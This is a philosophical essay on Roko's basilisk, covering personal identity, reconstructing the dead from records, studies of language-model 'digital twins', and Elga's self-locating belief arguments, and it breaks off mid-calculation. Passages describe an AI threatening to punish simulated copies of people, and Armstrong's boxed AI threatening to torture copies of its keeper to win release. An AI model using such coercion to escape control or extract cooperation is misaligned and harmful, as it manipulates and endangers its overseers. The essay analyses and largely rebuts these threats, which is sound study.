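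Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological view. On the *narrow* version, psychological continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. On the *wide* version, any reliable cause will do, and on the *widest*, any cause at all. He thinks the choice between them matters little. He compares an abnormal cause to artificial eyes that give a blind person accurate visual experiences, which would be as good as natural eyes even if we declined to call the result "seeing". He compares an unreliable cause to a treatment that rarely works but is just as good for the few patients it cures.

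The argument from division does not support this last step. Each half of the divided brain is living tissue from the original, so the normal cause is present throughout. Parfit (1993) grants that someone could accept the argument and still believe that the brain's survival matters greatly. He cites Peter Unger's view that all that matters is the continued existence of enough of the brain to support minimal mental functioning. Someone convinced by the division case can therefore still deny that a simulation of her gives her any reason to fear for herself.

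Parfit's replicas come from complete scans, but an AI might have only diaries and databases. Suppose the original wrote in her diary that she swam in a cold lake, and the AI gives the recreation a vivid apparent memory of the swim. A causal chain runs from her experience, through the diary, to that memory. This chain fails the narrow version of Parfit's criterion and passes the widest. On the wide version, the answer may differ from one detail to the next. If she was an honest diarist, a different swim would have led to a different entry, so the memory reliably reflects the fact that she swam, but not how the water felt to her if the AI took that from other people's descriptions of lakes.

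Williams distinguishes between recalling something, being reminded of it and learning it again, according to how much of the information is new input. If doctors stored the information from a man's brain in a device during repairs and then put it back, he thought it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man could not have his old memories. A recreation from a full scan resembles this case, except that the information never returns to the same body. A recreation from a diary has mostly learned about the original's life again.

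Records that other people made are weaker still. A photograph of her at the lake depends on her having been there, but it would look much the same whatever she was feeling. The climber's case has a similar flaw, because his companion's story came from the shout and not from the climber's experience of hearing it.

There also have to be many links. In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice, where she has never been. She has learned something of what it was like to be Paul, but a few such memories do not make her Paul. For the same reason, a recreation would not be the original if it had only a few of the original's memories and the AI had invented the rest of its mind. How much of a dead person's mind any records could supply is a separate question.

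Where the records are incomplete, the AI would have to guess, and some of its guesses would be right. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe the extreme case, a replica of you that arises by coincidence, as if someone painted a *Mona Lisa* without knowing that one already existed. The replica matches you perfectly, but you played no part in causing it. If "any cause" still requires *some* cause, the replica is not continuous with you even on the widest version. A correct guess by the AI is a small coincidence of the same kind, so it makes the recreation more like you but not more continuous with you.

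| How the later person comes about | Narrow version | Wide version | Widest version | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same brain goes on living | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | You |
| Simulation from a complete brain scan | Not continuous | Continuous | Continuous | You |
| Simulation from diaries and databases | Not continuous | Only if the records reliably fix enough of the mind | Continuous if enough of the mind traces back to you | You, if it is faithful |
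| Exact match by chance | Not continuous | Not continuous | Not continuous | You |

The last row raises a difficulty for Parfit. If the effect is what matters, as he says, and even an unreliable cause will do, it is unclear why there must be a cause at all. One answer is that without a cause, the replica's apparent memories are delusions that happen to be accurate. Anyone unconvinced by this will probably accept the pattern view, and should then worry as much about a simulation like Egbert's in another universe as about a recreation in our own future.

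### How philosophers answer

In 2009, the PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers whether a person would survive a teletransporter that used new matter. According to *Who Are You?*, by the physicist Carroll (2009), 337 accepted or leaned towards survival, 290 accepted or leaned towards death, and 304 gave some other answer. On personal identity in general, *What philosophers believe today* reports that 33.6% favoured the psychological view, 16.9% the biological view and 12.2% the further-fact view, while 37.3% gave some other answer.

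A teletransporter makes a living human body, whereas the AI would make a simulation, so a question about mind uploading is a closer match. The 2020 follow-up survey, which covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*), included one. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 54% answered "death", and people who thought they would survive teletransportation tended to think they would survive uploading.

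These figures give R3 some support, especially since uploading starts from a living brain and a recreation might start from much less. They provide little evidence about the stronger premise, because a follower of Parfit could answer "death" and still think this kind of death is about as good as survival. Many respondents also complained that the answer options were neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and Bourget and Chalmers agree in *Editors' thoughts* that this was often true.

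### Does the threat depend on identifying with the copy?

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that someone who rejects the pattern view will not feel the simulation's pain, so the AI would have no incentive to punish the simulation. The article also suggests treating the pattern view as, in principle, an arbitrary choice.

Whether a person will feel the simulation's pain does not depend on which theory of personal identity she accepts. If the recreation is her, she will feel its pain even if she believes it is someone else. The recreation might be her on the wide psychological view as well as on the pattern view.

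The article's reasoning would work if a person's own attitudes settled who she is. Some theories come close to this. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) reviews the idea that identity over time depends on our conventions, including versions in which the conventions are private. Williams thought a convention could decide who owned a piece of property after a bewildering series of changes, but could not sensibly guide what a person should fear. If two future situations are exactly the same for the person in pain, deciding to describe them differently is no reason to fear only one of them.

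The claim about incentives is stronger, because the AI's incentive depends on what people believe, whether or not they are right. But it doesn't account for people who would act to protect a copy even if they regarded it as someone else. Plenty of people would give something up to spare a stranger pain, and a copy who remembered their childhood and missed their friends would not be a complete stranger. So the threat can still influence some people who don't believe the copy would be them.

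A small calculation suggests how much. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that the recreation would be someone else, and cares a twentieth as much about a stranger's pain as about her own. If she were certain that the AI would punish the recreation, the threat should weigh with her about a quarter as much as the same threat against herself:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

Five-sixths of this comes from her doubt about R3 and a sixth from sympathy. The split would be different for a much more altruistic person. But an AI that relied on sympathy would not need to copy her, since any conscious being could be the hostage.

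## What could be rebuilt from a dead person's records

Even on views that allow a recreation to be the dead person, it could be her only if it reproduced enough of her mind. The AI would have to get that information from something that outlasts her. Her brain might survive in storage. Failing that, the AI might work from her letters, recordings and friends' memories. A more ambitious idea is that a superintelligence could calculate the past from the present state of the physical world.

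### A preserved brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the most direct method. Technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load this information into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. A perfect result would be what Chalmers calls a *functional isomorph* of the brain, in which each neuron has a counterpart that responds to inputs exactly as the neuron did.

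We can roughly estimate how much information the connections in a brain hold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them. If we list the connections neuron by neuron, each entry needs about 36 bits to identify the neuron at the other end, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, and another 5 bits to record the connection's strength on a scale of 32 levels.

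10¹⁴ connections × 41 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 500 terabytes

The true figure could be ten times higher, because some estimates put the number of connections at a quadrillion, and a working copy might also need details of each cell's chemistry. It could also be much lower, since neurons connect mostly to their neighbours and a good compression program could exploit that pattern.

Nobody knows whether present methods preserve this information. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, report that ice damages cell membranes during freezing, that the chemicals used to prevent ice may be toxic to cells, and that formalin, the cheapest preservative, seems to damage the connections between neurons. A method that combines chemical fixation with cold storage has won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation. Turchin and Chernyakov also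 describe *information-theoretic death*, the point after which no future technology could recover the information that made up a personality from the remains. Cremation brings a brain to that point at once, and burial does so more slowly.

Preservation therefore challenges premise R3, that the recreation is not the original, more than any other route does. But very few people arrange to be preserved, and anyone frightened by the prospect can decline.

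### Letters, recordings and other people's memories

Chalmers calls the second route *reconstructive uploading*. The AI would work from medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings and what others said about her. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence "could go a long way" with these, because human brains share so much structure that a little information about one might reveal a lot. But when he suggests that an AI might get close to a functional isomorph, he assumes it has detailed brain images as well as extensive video, and few people leave such images.

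Ordinary records are small by comparison. For *Who are you? The Personal Imitation Game*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) collected 434,085 messages that the lead author sent or received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He sent 38.9% of them, or about 1.2 million words if his messages averaged seven words, as messages did in the team's chat experiments. The other figures below assume that a person speaks 16,000 words a day, and use Turchin and Chernyakov's estimate for someone who records her life as thoroughly as possible.

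| What survives | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Messages one man sent in about a decade | 7 megabytes |
| Every word a person speaks in seventy years, as text | 2.5 gigabytes |
| Constant audio and video, self-descriptions and test results | Tens of terabytes |
| A list of the brain's connections | 500 terabytes |

The video is less useful than its size suggests, since most of it shows walls and furniture.

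If it takes N bits to specify a mind and the records supply R of them, about 2^(N − R) different minds fit the records equally well. Each yes-or-no fact that the records leave open doubles the number of candidates, so a hundred open facts leave about 10³⁰ possible minds. Even if regularities in the brain shrank the list of connections a thousandfold, to 500 gigabytes, a transcript of everything the person ever said would still be 200 times too small to specify them.

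Many of the missing facts wouldn't matter. The AI doesn't need to know what she had for lunch on some Tuesday in 2011, which she had forgotten herself, because psychological continuity requires enough links to her past, not all of them. But some are central to who she was. Suppose two women each write to a sister, "I'm so glad you came." One means it, while the other has dreaded these visits for thirty years and never told anyone. An AI with only the letters could not tell which woman it was rebuilding.

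Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that the AI could narrow the possibilities by simulating the dead person's upbringing, starting from her DNA, and correcting the simulation wherever it departed from a known fact about her life. They expect this to work well only for people who lived recently, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially as records decay. Even for recent people, many possibilities may remain. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA and usually grow up in the same home, yet nobody could recover one twin's private thoughts by studying the other.

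Under this proposal, the AI would fill the remaining gaps at random. In one example, the records show that a man was named either John Smith or John Simpson, and a quantum random generator picks the surname. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, half of the resulting worlds get a Smith and half get a Simpson. There is also a parallel world in which the dead man really was Simpson, and an AI there does the same, so together the two AIs bring back as much of each man as there was before.

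That might comfort someone who hopes for resurrection, but it gives a frightened person little extra reason to worry. It works only if there are parallel worlds and an accidental match counts as the same person, which only something like the pattern view allows. It also suits an AI that wants everybody back, and may not mind which world each person came from, much better than one that wants to punish a particular woman for refusing. With a hundred facts about her unknown, the punishing AI would almost certainly be punishing somebody else.

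### Computing the past

Turchin and Chernyakov also mention the idea that an AI could reconstruct a dead person without records. They write that the universe never loses information at the most basic physical level, so a sufficiently powerful computer could calculate backwards from the present. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* objects that nobody could recover the lost data without reversing entropy.

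These two claims can both be true. Suppose someone burns a diary. The known laws of physics are reversible, so the exact final state of the ash, smoke, heat and light would in principle determine what the diary said. But to anyone who examines them less than exactly, the remains look like those of any other diary. Entropy has risen in the sense that the difference between one text and another now lies in the precise arrangement of about 10²⁵ atoms and of the light that left the fire.

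An AI could not collect all of that. Light that escaped into space from the fire a century ago is now a hundred light years away, and nothing the AI sends after it can catch up. Turchin and Chernyakov concede that watching the past through a distant telescope would require faster-than-light travel, unless black holes bent some of the light back. The smoke that stayed behind is hardly more useful. Air molecules collide billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies any error in the AI's measurements, so a backward calculation would go wrong almost immediately. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring the complete state of an unknown system.

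A superintelligence could get more out of surviving evidence than a human historian could, and might find traces that nobody now thinks to look for. But it could not recover by reasoning any evidence that has left the solar system. Turchin and Chernyakov rank cryonics as the method most likely to succeed, followed by reconstruction from records, and call all other methods more hypothetical.

### How well language models imitate particular people

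Reconstruction from records is the only route that researchers can already try, in a crude form. They give a language model information about someone and compare its answers with that person's. The best-known attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), draws on two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 American adults. In the version of November 2026, simulations that used both interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers on the General Social Survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

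This score overstates how close the simulations are to copies, because simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 60.4%. Much of the score comes from what people of a certain kind tend to say. The interviews and surveys also did not improve predictions of what participants did in economic experiments with real money at stake.

Peng, Gui and colleagues tested this more severely in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built "digital twins" of people who had answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would score 0.833.

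| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the individual | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlations measure how well the twins predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others, with 1 as a perfect score. The long questionnaire improved these predictions slightly but barely brought the twins' answers closer to the real ones. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the individual than to those of the people they represented. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the team's main model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where most models stayed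 close to the population average.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that digital twins can reproduce an experiment's overall result while capturing almost none of the differences between the individuals in it. In one experiment on how wording affects choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. Yet the correlation between each person's departure from the average and her twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a follow-up about attitudes towards political parties, where the models had the most relevant fact about each person, the best of six models reached a correlation of 0.222.

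Imitations do better in conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model the lead author's message archive, a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners and had to say which was him. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the AI over a friend impersonating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose him over the AI. Neither result is distinguishable from chance with so few rounds.

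Passing for someone in these games does not show that the AI has captured much of that person, because friends could often pass for one another too. In earlier games without an AI, players had to tell a friend from another friend who was impersonating them, and they succeeded in only 17 of 30 rounds. They discussed set topics, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions that would have given the answer away.

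Results in other tests depend heavily on the judge and the method. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose simulated replies about as often as a man's real ones, or more often, but seven of his acquaintances preferred the real replies. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained models on individuals' messages and gave them a searchable memory. Participants took these models for the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best method that used instructions alone. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models a sample of writing from each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked them to write in that reviewer's style. Most failed, and Gemini 3 Pro did best largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples.

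None of this limits what a superintelligence could do. Researchers have already got more from the same material with better methods. Park and colleagues raised their score to 75.2% by training a model on other participants' answers, which fits Chalmers's point that knowledge of people in general helps to fill in the details of a particular person. But Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full questionnaire worked about as well. A cleverer AI would get more from the full questionnaire if their models were unable to use the extra detail, but not if that detail contained little that mattered.

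### Whether a recreation would feel anything

A recreation that talked like the original might have no experiences. According to biological theories of consciousness, no computer simulation could have any. Functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough for experience, whatever the system is made of.

Chalmers favours functionalism. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If she ends up without consciousness, it must have either vanished when a single part went in or faded while she sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she stays conscious throughout.

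Even if that is right, it applies only to systems that match a brain part by part, which a language model with someone's old messages does not do. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also think accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious, but they tentatively propose that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. They also say some systems might mimic suffering without feeling it.

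An inaccurate recreation could still be conscious. If the AI built a complete, working human mind and invented whatever the records left out, that mind would not be the original person, but it could feel as much as anyone, and hurting it would be as wrong as hurting anyone else. Poor records therefore give a person who fears being recreated some reassurance about her own fate, but no reassurance that the AI's victims wouldn't suffer.

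The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the computational side of this puzzle vivid in *A Simulacrum of Revenge*. A djinn wants revenge on a human and decides to get it by simulating him in distress. At first it calculates the state of the man and his surroundings one moment after another, which is exhausting. Then it finds a shortcut. Quantum mechanics allows it to write the whole state as a sum of states with definite energies:

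state at time t = Σ cₙ × e^(−iEₙt/ħ) × (energy state n)

Here Eₙ is the energy of each state, cₙ gives its share in the sum, and ħ is a constant of nature. Each term rotates at its own steady rate, so once the djinn has worked out the energies and shares, it can calculate the man's state at any moment without calculating the moments in between.

This makes the djinn uneasy. If it calculates only a tenth of the moments, does the man suffer a tenth as much? A single moment in which he *remembers* suffering hardly seems enough for an experience. Yet the calculation contains the same information as the full simulation, so perhaps the suffering existed as soon as the djinn chose the starting state, before it calculated anything. In that case, just imagining a happy version of the man would have created happiness too. The djinn cannot tell which step was its revenge.

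A functionalist can reasonably answer that, if consciousness depends on causal organisation, it matters that each state of the simulation brings about the next, as each state of a brain does. This happens in the step-by-step calculation, but not between isolated moments taken from the formula. On this view, an AI could therefore have a complete mathematical description of a person's reactions without anyone having felt them. That still leaves open how many steps an experience needs and how finely the djinn must divide them.

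### The fidelity dilemma

There is a tempting argument that the AI's knowledge of the original makes her safe however good or bad it is:

- F1. Either the AI's model of her foresees that she will refuse to help, or it does not.
- F2. If it does, the AI knows that threatening her is pointless and will not punish her.
- F3. If it does not, the model is too crude to be her, so punishing it does not harm her.
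- F4. So she is safe either way.

F2 depends on whether a rational AI has an incentive to make or carry out pointless threats. F3, which is about how closely a copy could match the dead person, is weaker than it sounds.

A faithful copy can make a different choice from the original. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later, though they were still the same people. Suppose an AI had a perfect scan of a woman's brain from two weeks before she decided, after much hesitation, not to donate. The scan might well decide to donate, because the decision was close enough for something small to tip it. That difference would not show that the scan was too crude to be her.

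F3 also assumes that the AI punishes the same model it used for the prediction. The AI could instead predict with a simple model and later build the recreation from a better source. An AI that arrives after her death might not need to predict her choice at all, since her bank statements would show whether she gave.

An AI could foresee a person's choice without having captured who they are, because a single choice can be very easy to predict. If 999 out of every 1,000 people who hear of the basilisk would refuse to help, a program that prints "she will refuse" for everybody is right 99.9% of the time, but it isn't a copy of any of them. For much the same reason, fourteen demographic facts were about as good for prediction as 500 answers in the study by Peng and colleagues.

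| | Detailed enough to be her | Far too thin to be her |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees her refusal | A full scan, if her mind was made up | A program that predicts refusal for everyone |
| Does not foresee it | A full scan, if the decision was close | A chatbot that knows a few of her letters |

The dilemma would work only if no model belonged in the lower left box. It would make sense to treat fear of a machine that predicts well as fear of being copied only if no model belonged in the upper right box.

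The one-line program would be of little use for making threats, however, because it is wrong about the one person in a thousand who would help. An AI looking for responsive people has to know how individuals differ, and Wang and colleagues found that the twins were weakest at capturing those differences. A few well-chosen facts might still be enough, such as whether someone has read about the basilisk, has money to spare and has given in to threats before. An AI that knew those three things could pick its targets quite well while knowing almost nothing about what it was like to be any of them.

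## Whether you could already be the copy

Suppose R3 is true, so that any copy of the original is someone else. By the repaired Reply A, the original then has no reason to fear for herself, but she can take comfort in this only if she knows she is the original. A *replay* is a simulation that relives the original's life, including the moment of choice, without knowing that it is a simulation. A replay of a woman deciding whether to help would have her worries and childhood memories. It would reason through Reply A exactly as she did, conclude that only a copy could suffer, and feel reassured when it should not.

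Such a woman has *self-locating uncertainty*, which means she doesn't know which of several indistinguishable individuals she is, or which moment she is in. She could know the world's complete history, including that it contains one original and one replay, and still not know which of them she was.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes the best-known case of this kind. Dr. Evil plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, "Dup", who lives in a replica of the battlestation and has exactly the same experiences, including reading this letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies or misleads.

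Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because nothing in his experience distinguishes him from Dup. Dr. Evil might object that he is safe on the moon and doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Dup, who wrongly believes that he is Dr. Evil, is thinking the same thing with the same confidence. Since Dr. Evil's plans are not worth the risk of torture, Elga concludes that he should surrender.

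The argument does not depend on any theory of personal identity. It works even if Dr. Evil is certain that Dup is a different person and has no sympathy for him. It doesn't need acausal influence either. If he is Dup, surrendering will *cause* the Force to treat him well, so a causal decision theorist can accept the argument. This makes it the strongest answer to Reply A.

### The indifference principle

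Elga uses the idea of a predicament to work out how unsure Dr. Evil should be. A predicament is a complete possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Two predicaments are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike to the people in them. According to Elga's indifference principle, similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief, so Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dr. Evil. If the Force had made a thousand duplicates, he should put his chance of being the original at 1 in 1,001.

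Remembering Dr. Evil's life doesn't show that he is Dr. Evil rather than the copy. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, the fact that he remembers no earlier waking is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind accurately record Dr. Evil's childhood, but he would have the same memories if he were the copy.

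The restriction to a single possible world matters because, as Elga says, it would be absurd to give equal credence to *all* predicaments that feel alike. You would then have to think yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living an ordinary life. We can reasonably give very little credence to the idea that most of our beliefs about the world are false. But if Dr. Evil turns out to be Dup, his beliefs about the world were correct, including his belief that there is a duplicate in a laboratory, and he was wrong only about which person he was.

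Elga illustrates this with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He now has a good reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains, and someone who has never seen such a laboratory does not have that reason.

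### The coin and the coma

Elga also tries to prove that the credences must be equal. A man called Al knows that researchers will duplicate him in his sleep, and that he and the duplicate will wake the next morning in indistinguishable states. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. They duplicate Al however it lands.

Let *a* be the credence that Al, on waking, should give to being Al. There are four possibilities:

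| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.1a | 0.9a |
| He is the duplicate | 0.1(1 − a) | 0.9(1 − a) |

The proof has three premises:

- E1. When Al wakes, he should be 10% confident that the coin landed heads.
- E2. If he then learned that he was Al, he should still be 10% confident of heads, because the toss had no bearing on the duplication.
- E3. If he learned instead that *either* he was Al and the coin landed heads *or* he was the duplicate and it landed tails, he should still be 10% confident of heads.

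The table follows from E1 and E2. The information in E3 leaves only the top left and bottom right cells, so E3 requires that

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

This is true only if a = ½, so anyone who accepts all three premises must divide their credence equally.

Elga admits that E3 is controversial and defends it with another case, in which the researchers let only one person wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes can work out exactly what E3 describes, that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Al was 10% confident of heads when he went to sleep. Elga argues that he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss since then, so he should still be 10% confident.

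Elga argues that Al should not infer from his memories that the coin landed heads, because whoever woke would have the same memories and announce with the same relief that he had made it. If the researchers ran the experiment on 1,000 people, about 900 of those celebrating would be duplicates.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this defence is circular. They argue that Al *has* lost information, because he no longer knows who he is, and has also gained some, because he now knows that his identity is linked to the toss. If he was 90% confident of being Al before he took this link into account, the left side of the equation becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), so his confidence in heads should jump from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he initially thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

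Elga replied by email that E3 could be an undefended premise if it was credible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find E3 credible in its own right. The count of 900 mistaken celebrations gives E3 some support. But a critic could answer that Al wants to be right about *himself*, and that whenever Al is the one who wakes, "I am Al and the coin landed heads" is true. The count will persuade only people who already think they should reason as anyone in their state might.

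The dispute makes little practical difference to Dr. Evil. Azhar and colleagues deny only that logic forces him to divide his credence equally. They think doing so is reasonable when there is no evidence either way, and they agree that he should surrender, assuming he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

### Risk, uncertainty and too many duplicates

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle itself. His main objection uses the distinction the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, since she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to give it an exact probability. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil is likewise uncertain whether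 he is the copy, and that ignorance should not yield a precise guide to action.

He suggests using a range of credences. Dr. Evil might give both "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" a range from 40% to 60%, or even from 0% to 100%. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning exactly 50% to either.

Weatherson uses a horse race to show how this affects the coma case. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but nothing about the horses. At first she should be one-sixth confident that he rolled a two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, which tells her that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won. As she has no exact probability for horse two winning, she no longer has one for his having rolled a two. In the same way, once Al knows that who he is depends on how the coin landed, he has no exact probability for heads if he has none for being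 Al. He may have no reason to become more or less confident of heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to stay at 10%.

Weatherson also argues that the principle fails when there is no limit to the number of duplicates. In one case, Dr. Evil rolls a die and will torture Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he makes two duplicates of Odysseus as he was on entering the room, and rolls again for both of them. If that roll isn't a six, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each Odysseus has a one-in-six chance of being tortured on his own roll. But if the process ends at the first roll, the only Odysseus is a victim. If it ends at the second, two out of three are victims, and if it ends at the third, four out of seven are. The proportion is always more than half, so by the indifference principle each Odysseus should apparently be more than 50% confident that he is a victim.

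Weatherson thinks the best way to avoid the contradiction is to give up the principle, though he concedes that his argument is not conclusive. The argument is also weaker for an AI with finite resources. If Dr. Evil had to stop after twenty rolls, there would be one outcome in which nobody was hurt, and it would contain far more duplicates than most of the others. Victims would then no longer be the majority in every outcome, so the contradiction would disappear.

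Some philosophers would object earlier in the argument, to the claim that Dr. Evil and Dup have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. On that view, if Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, he has evidence that Dup lacks, even though everything feels the same to both. This could justify an original in ignoring the possibility that he is a copy, but a replay would give the same justification and be wrong.

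Neither Weatherson's ranges nor the charge of circularity shows that Dr. Evil can be sure who he is. A range from 0% to 100% leaves open the possibility that he is a copy. But if these critics are right, any exact figure for the chance of being a copy is less trustworthy than the arithmetic behind it might suggest.

Elga was uneasy about his conclusion for a different reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and facing torture if it *surrendered*. When he read the letter, he should then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked that the Earth's fate might depend on "this kind of brain race". A basilisk would have the same problem. Its replays would influence a well-informed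 person only if they outnumbered any replays that somebody else would punish for helping the basilisk.

### An AI in a box

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong posted a version on LessWrong, a thought experiment in which an AI makes the threat. A superintelligent AI can communicate only through a text terminal, and its keeper, Dave, refuses to release it. The AI says it will make several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture those that refuse to let it out. Each copy, it says, will relive his last five minutes exactly. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

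Every copy would read the same words as Dave, so he cannot rule out being a copy on the grounds that the AI has only said what it *will* do. If he believed there were three million copies, by Elga's principle he should put his chance of being outside the box at 1 in 3,000,001.

But Dave has little reason to believe the AI. Dr. Evil's letter came from people he knew to be truthful, whereas Dave has only the word of a machine that wants to escape, and it is hard to see how the machine could have copied his brain from a typed conversation. Armstrong also suggests considering a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, which makes the threat much stronger.

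Giving in also has different effects. Dr. Evil's surrender saves the Earth, which may make Elga's conclusion easier to accept. Dave's surrender would release a machine that has just threatened to torture millions of people. Even if he were quite unsure whether he was a copy, he could refuse in order to protect everyone outside.

### Recreations and replays

A recreation that the AI punishes for the original's past conduct would wake up in what was obviously the future, perhaps after a last memory of a hospital bed. A woman reading at her kitchen table today is having no such experience, so she knows she is not that recreation, and Elga's principle gives her no reason to doubt it. Only a replay of her life could make her doubt that she is the original, because only then would a copy have the same experience of sitting at the kitchen table.

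| | Recreation that wakes in the future | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What it experiences | A later world, with memories of the original's life | The original's life, apparently for the first time |
| Could a person today already be one? | No | Perhaps |
| Does her fear for herself depend on the copy being her? | Yes | No |

A recreation can still frighten her for a different reason, which Elga illustrates in an interview with the physicist Carroll. In the example, a teletransporter sends a traveller's information to the starship *Enterprise*, where something pleasant awaits him, and to a hundred identical-looking rooms on ships called *Potemkin*, where something less pleasant awaits. Elga asks whether the traveller should be as scared as someone facing a 50% chance of a bad experience, or much more scared. The traveller is wondering what he will experience next, not who he already is, and he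 is assuming that at least one of the people who wake up will be him. A person who dreads waking up as a recreation makes the same assumption, so her fear makes sense only if R3 is false.

A replay would be harder to build than a recreation in one respect. The AI would have to simulate the original's mind and also her surroundings, including her friends, the weather and whatever she was reading, well enough that the copy noticed nothing wrong.

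In another respect it would be easier, because a replay doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the AI has no record of the colour of the original's curtains, and guesses blue when they were green. The replay would see blue curtains and remember buying them. Strictly, Elga's principle no longer applies, since the two women's experiences can now be told apart. But neither woman can use her curtains to tell which one she is, because neither knows the colour of the other's. Gaps in the records make it less likely that a copy would be the original, but they are much weaker evidence that a living person is not a copy.

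### How likely is it that you are a replay?

Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, but someone frightened by the basilisk doesn't know whether any replays of her exist. Elga's principle doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it compares only individuals within the same possible world. The frightened person also has to divide her credence between worlds with replays and worlds without them.

Suppose there is a probability p = 0.001 that an AI runs N = 1,000 replays of a woman's life and punishes those that refuse to help, and that otherwise nobody runs any. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

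One rule is to let each possible world keep the probability it had before she considered who she might be. The world with replays then has a total credence of 0.001, which she divides equally among its 1,001 inhabitants who share her experiences. A thousand of them are replays, so her credence that she is a replay is

p × N/(N + 1) = 0.001 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 0.001

The other rule is to weight each world by the number of people in it whom she might be. The world without replays gets a weight of 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The world with replays gets 0.001 × 1,001 = 1.001, of which the replays account for 1. Her credence that she is a replay is now

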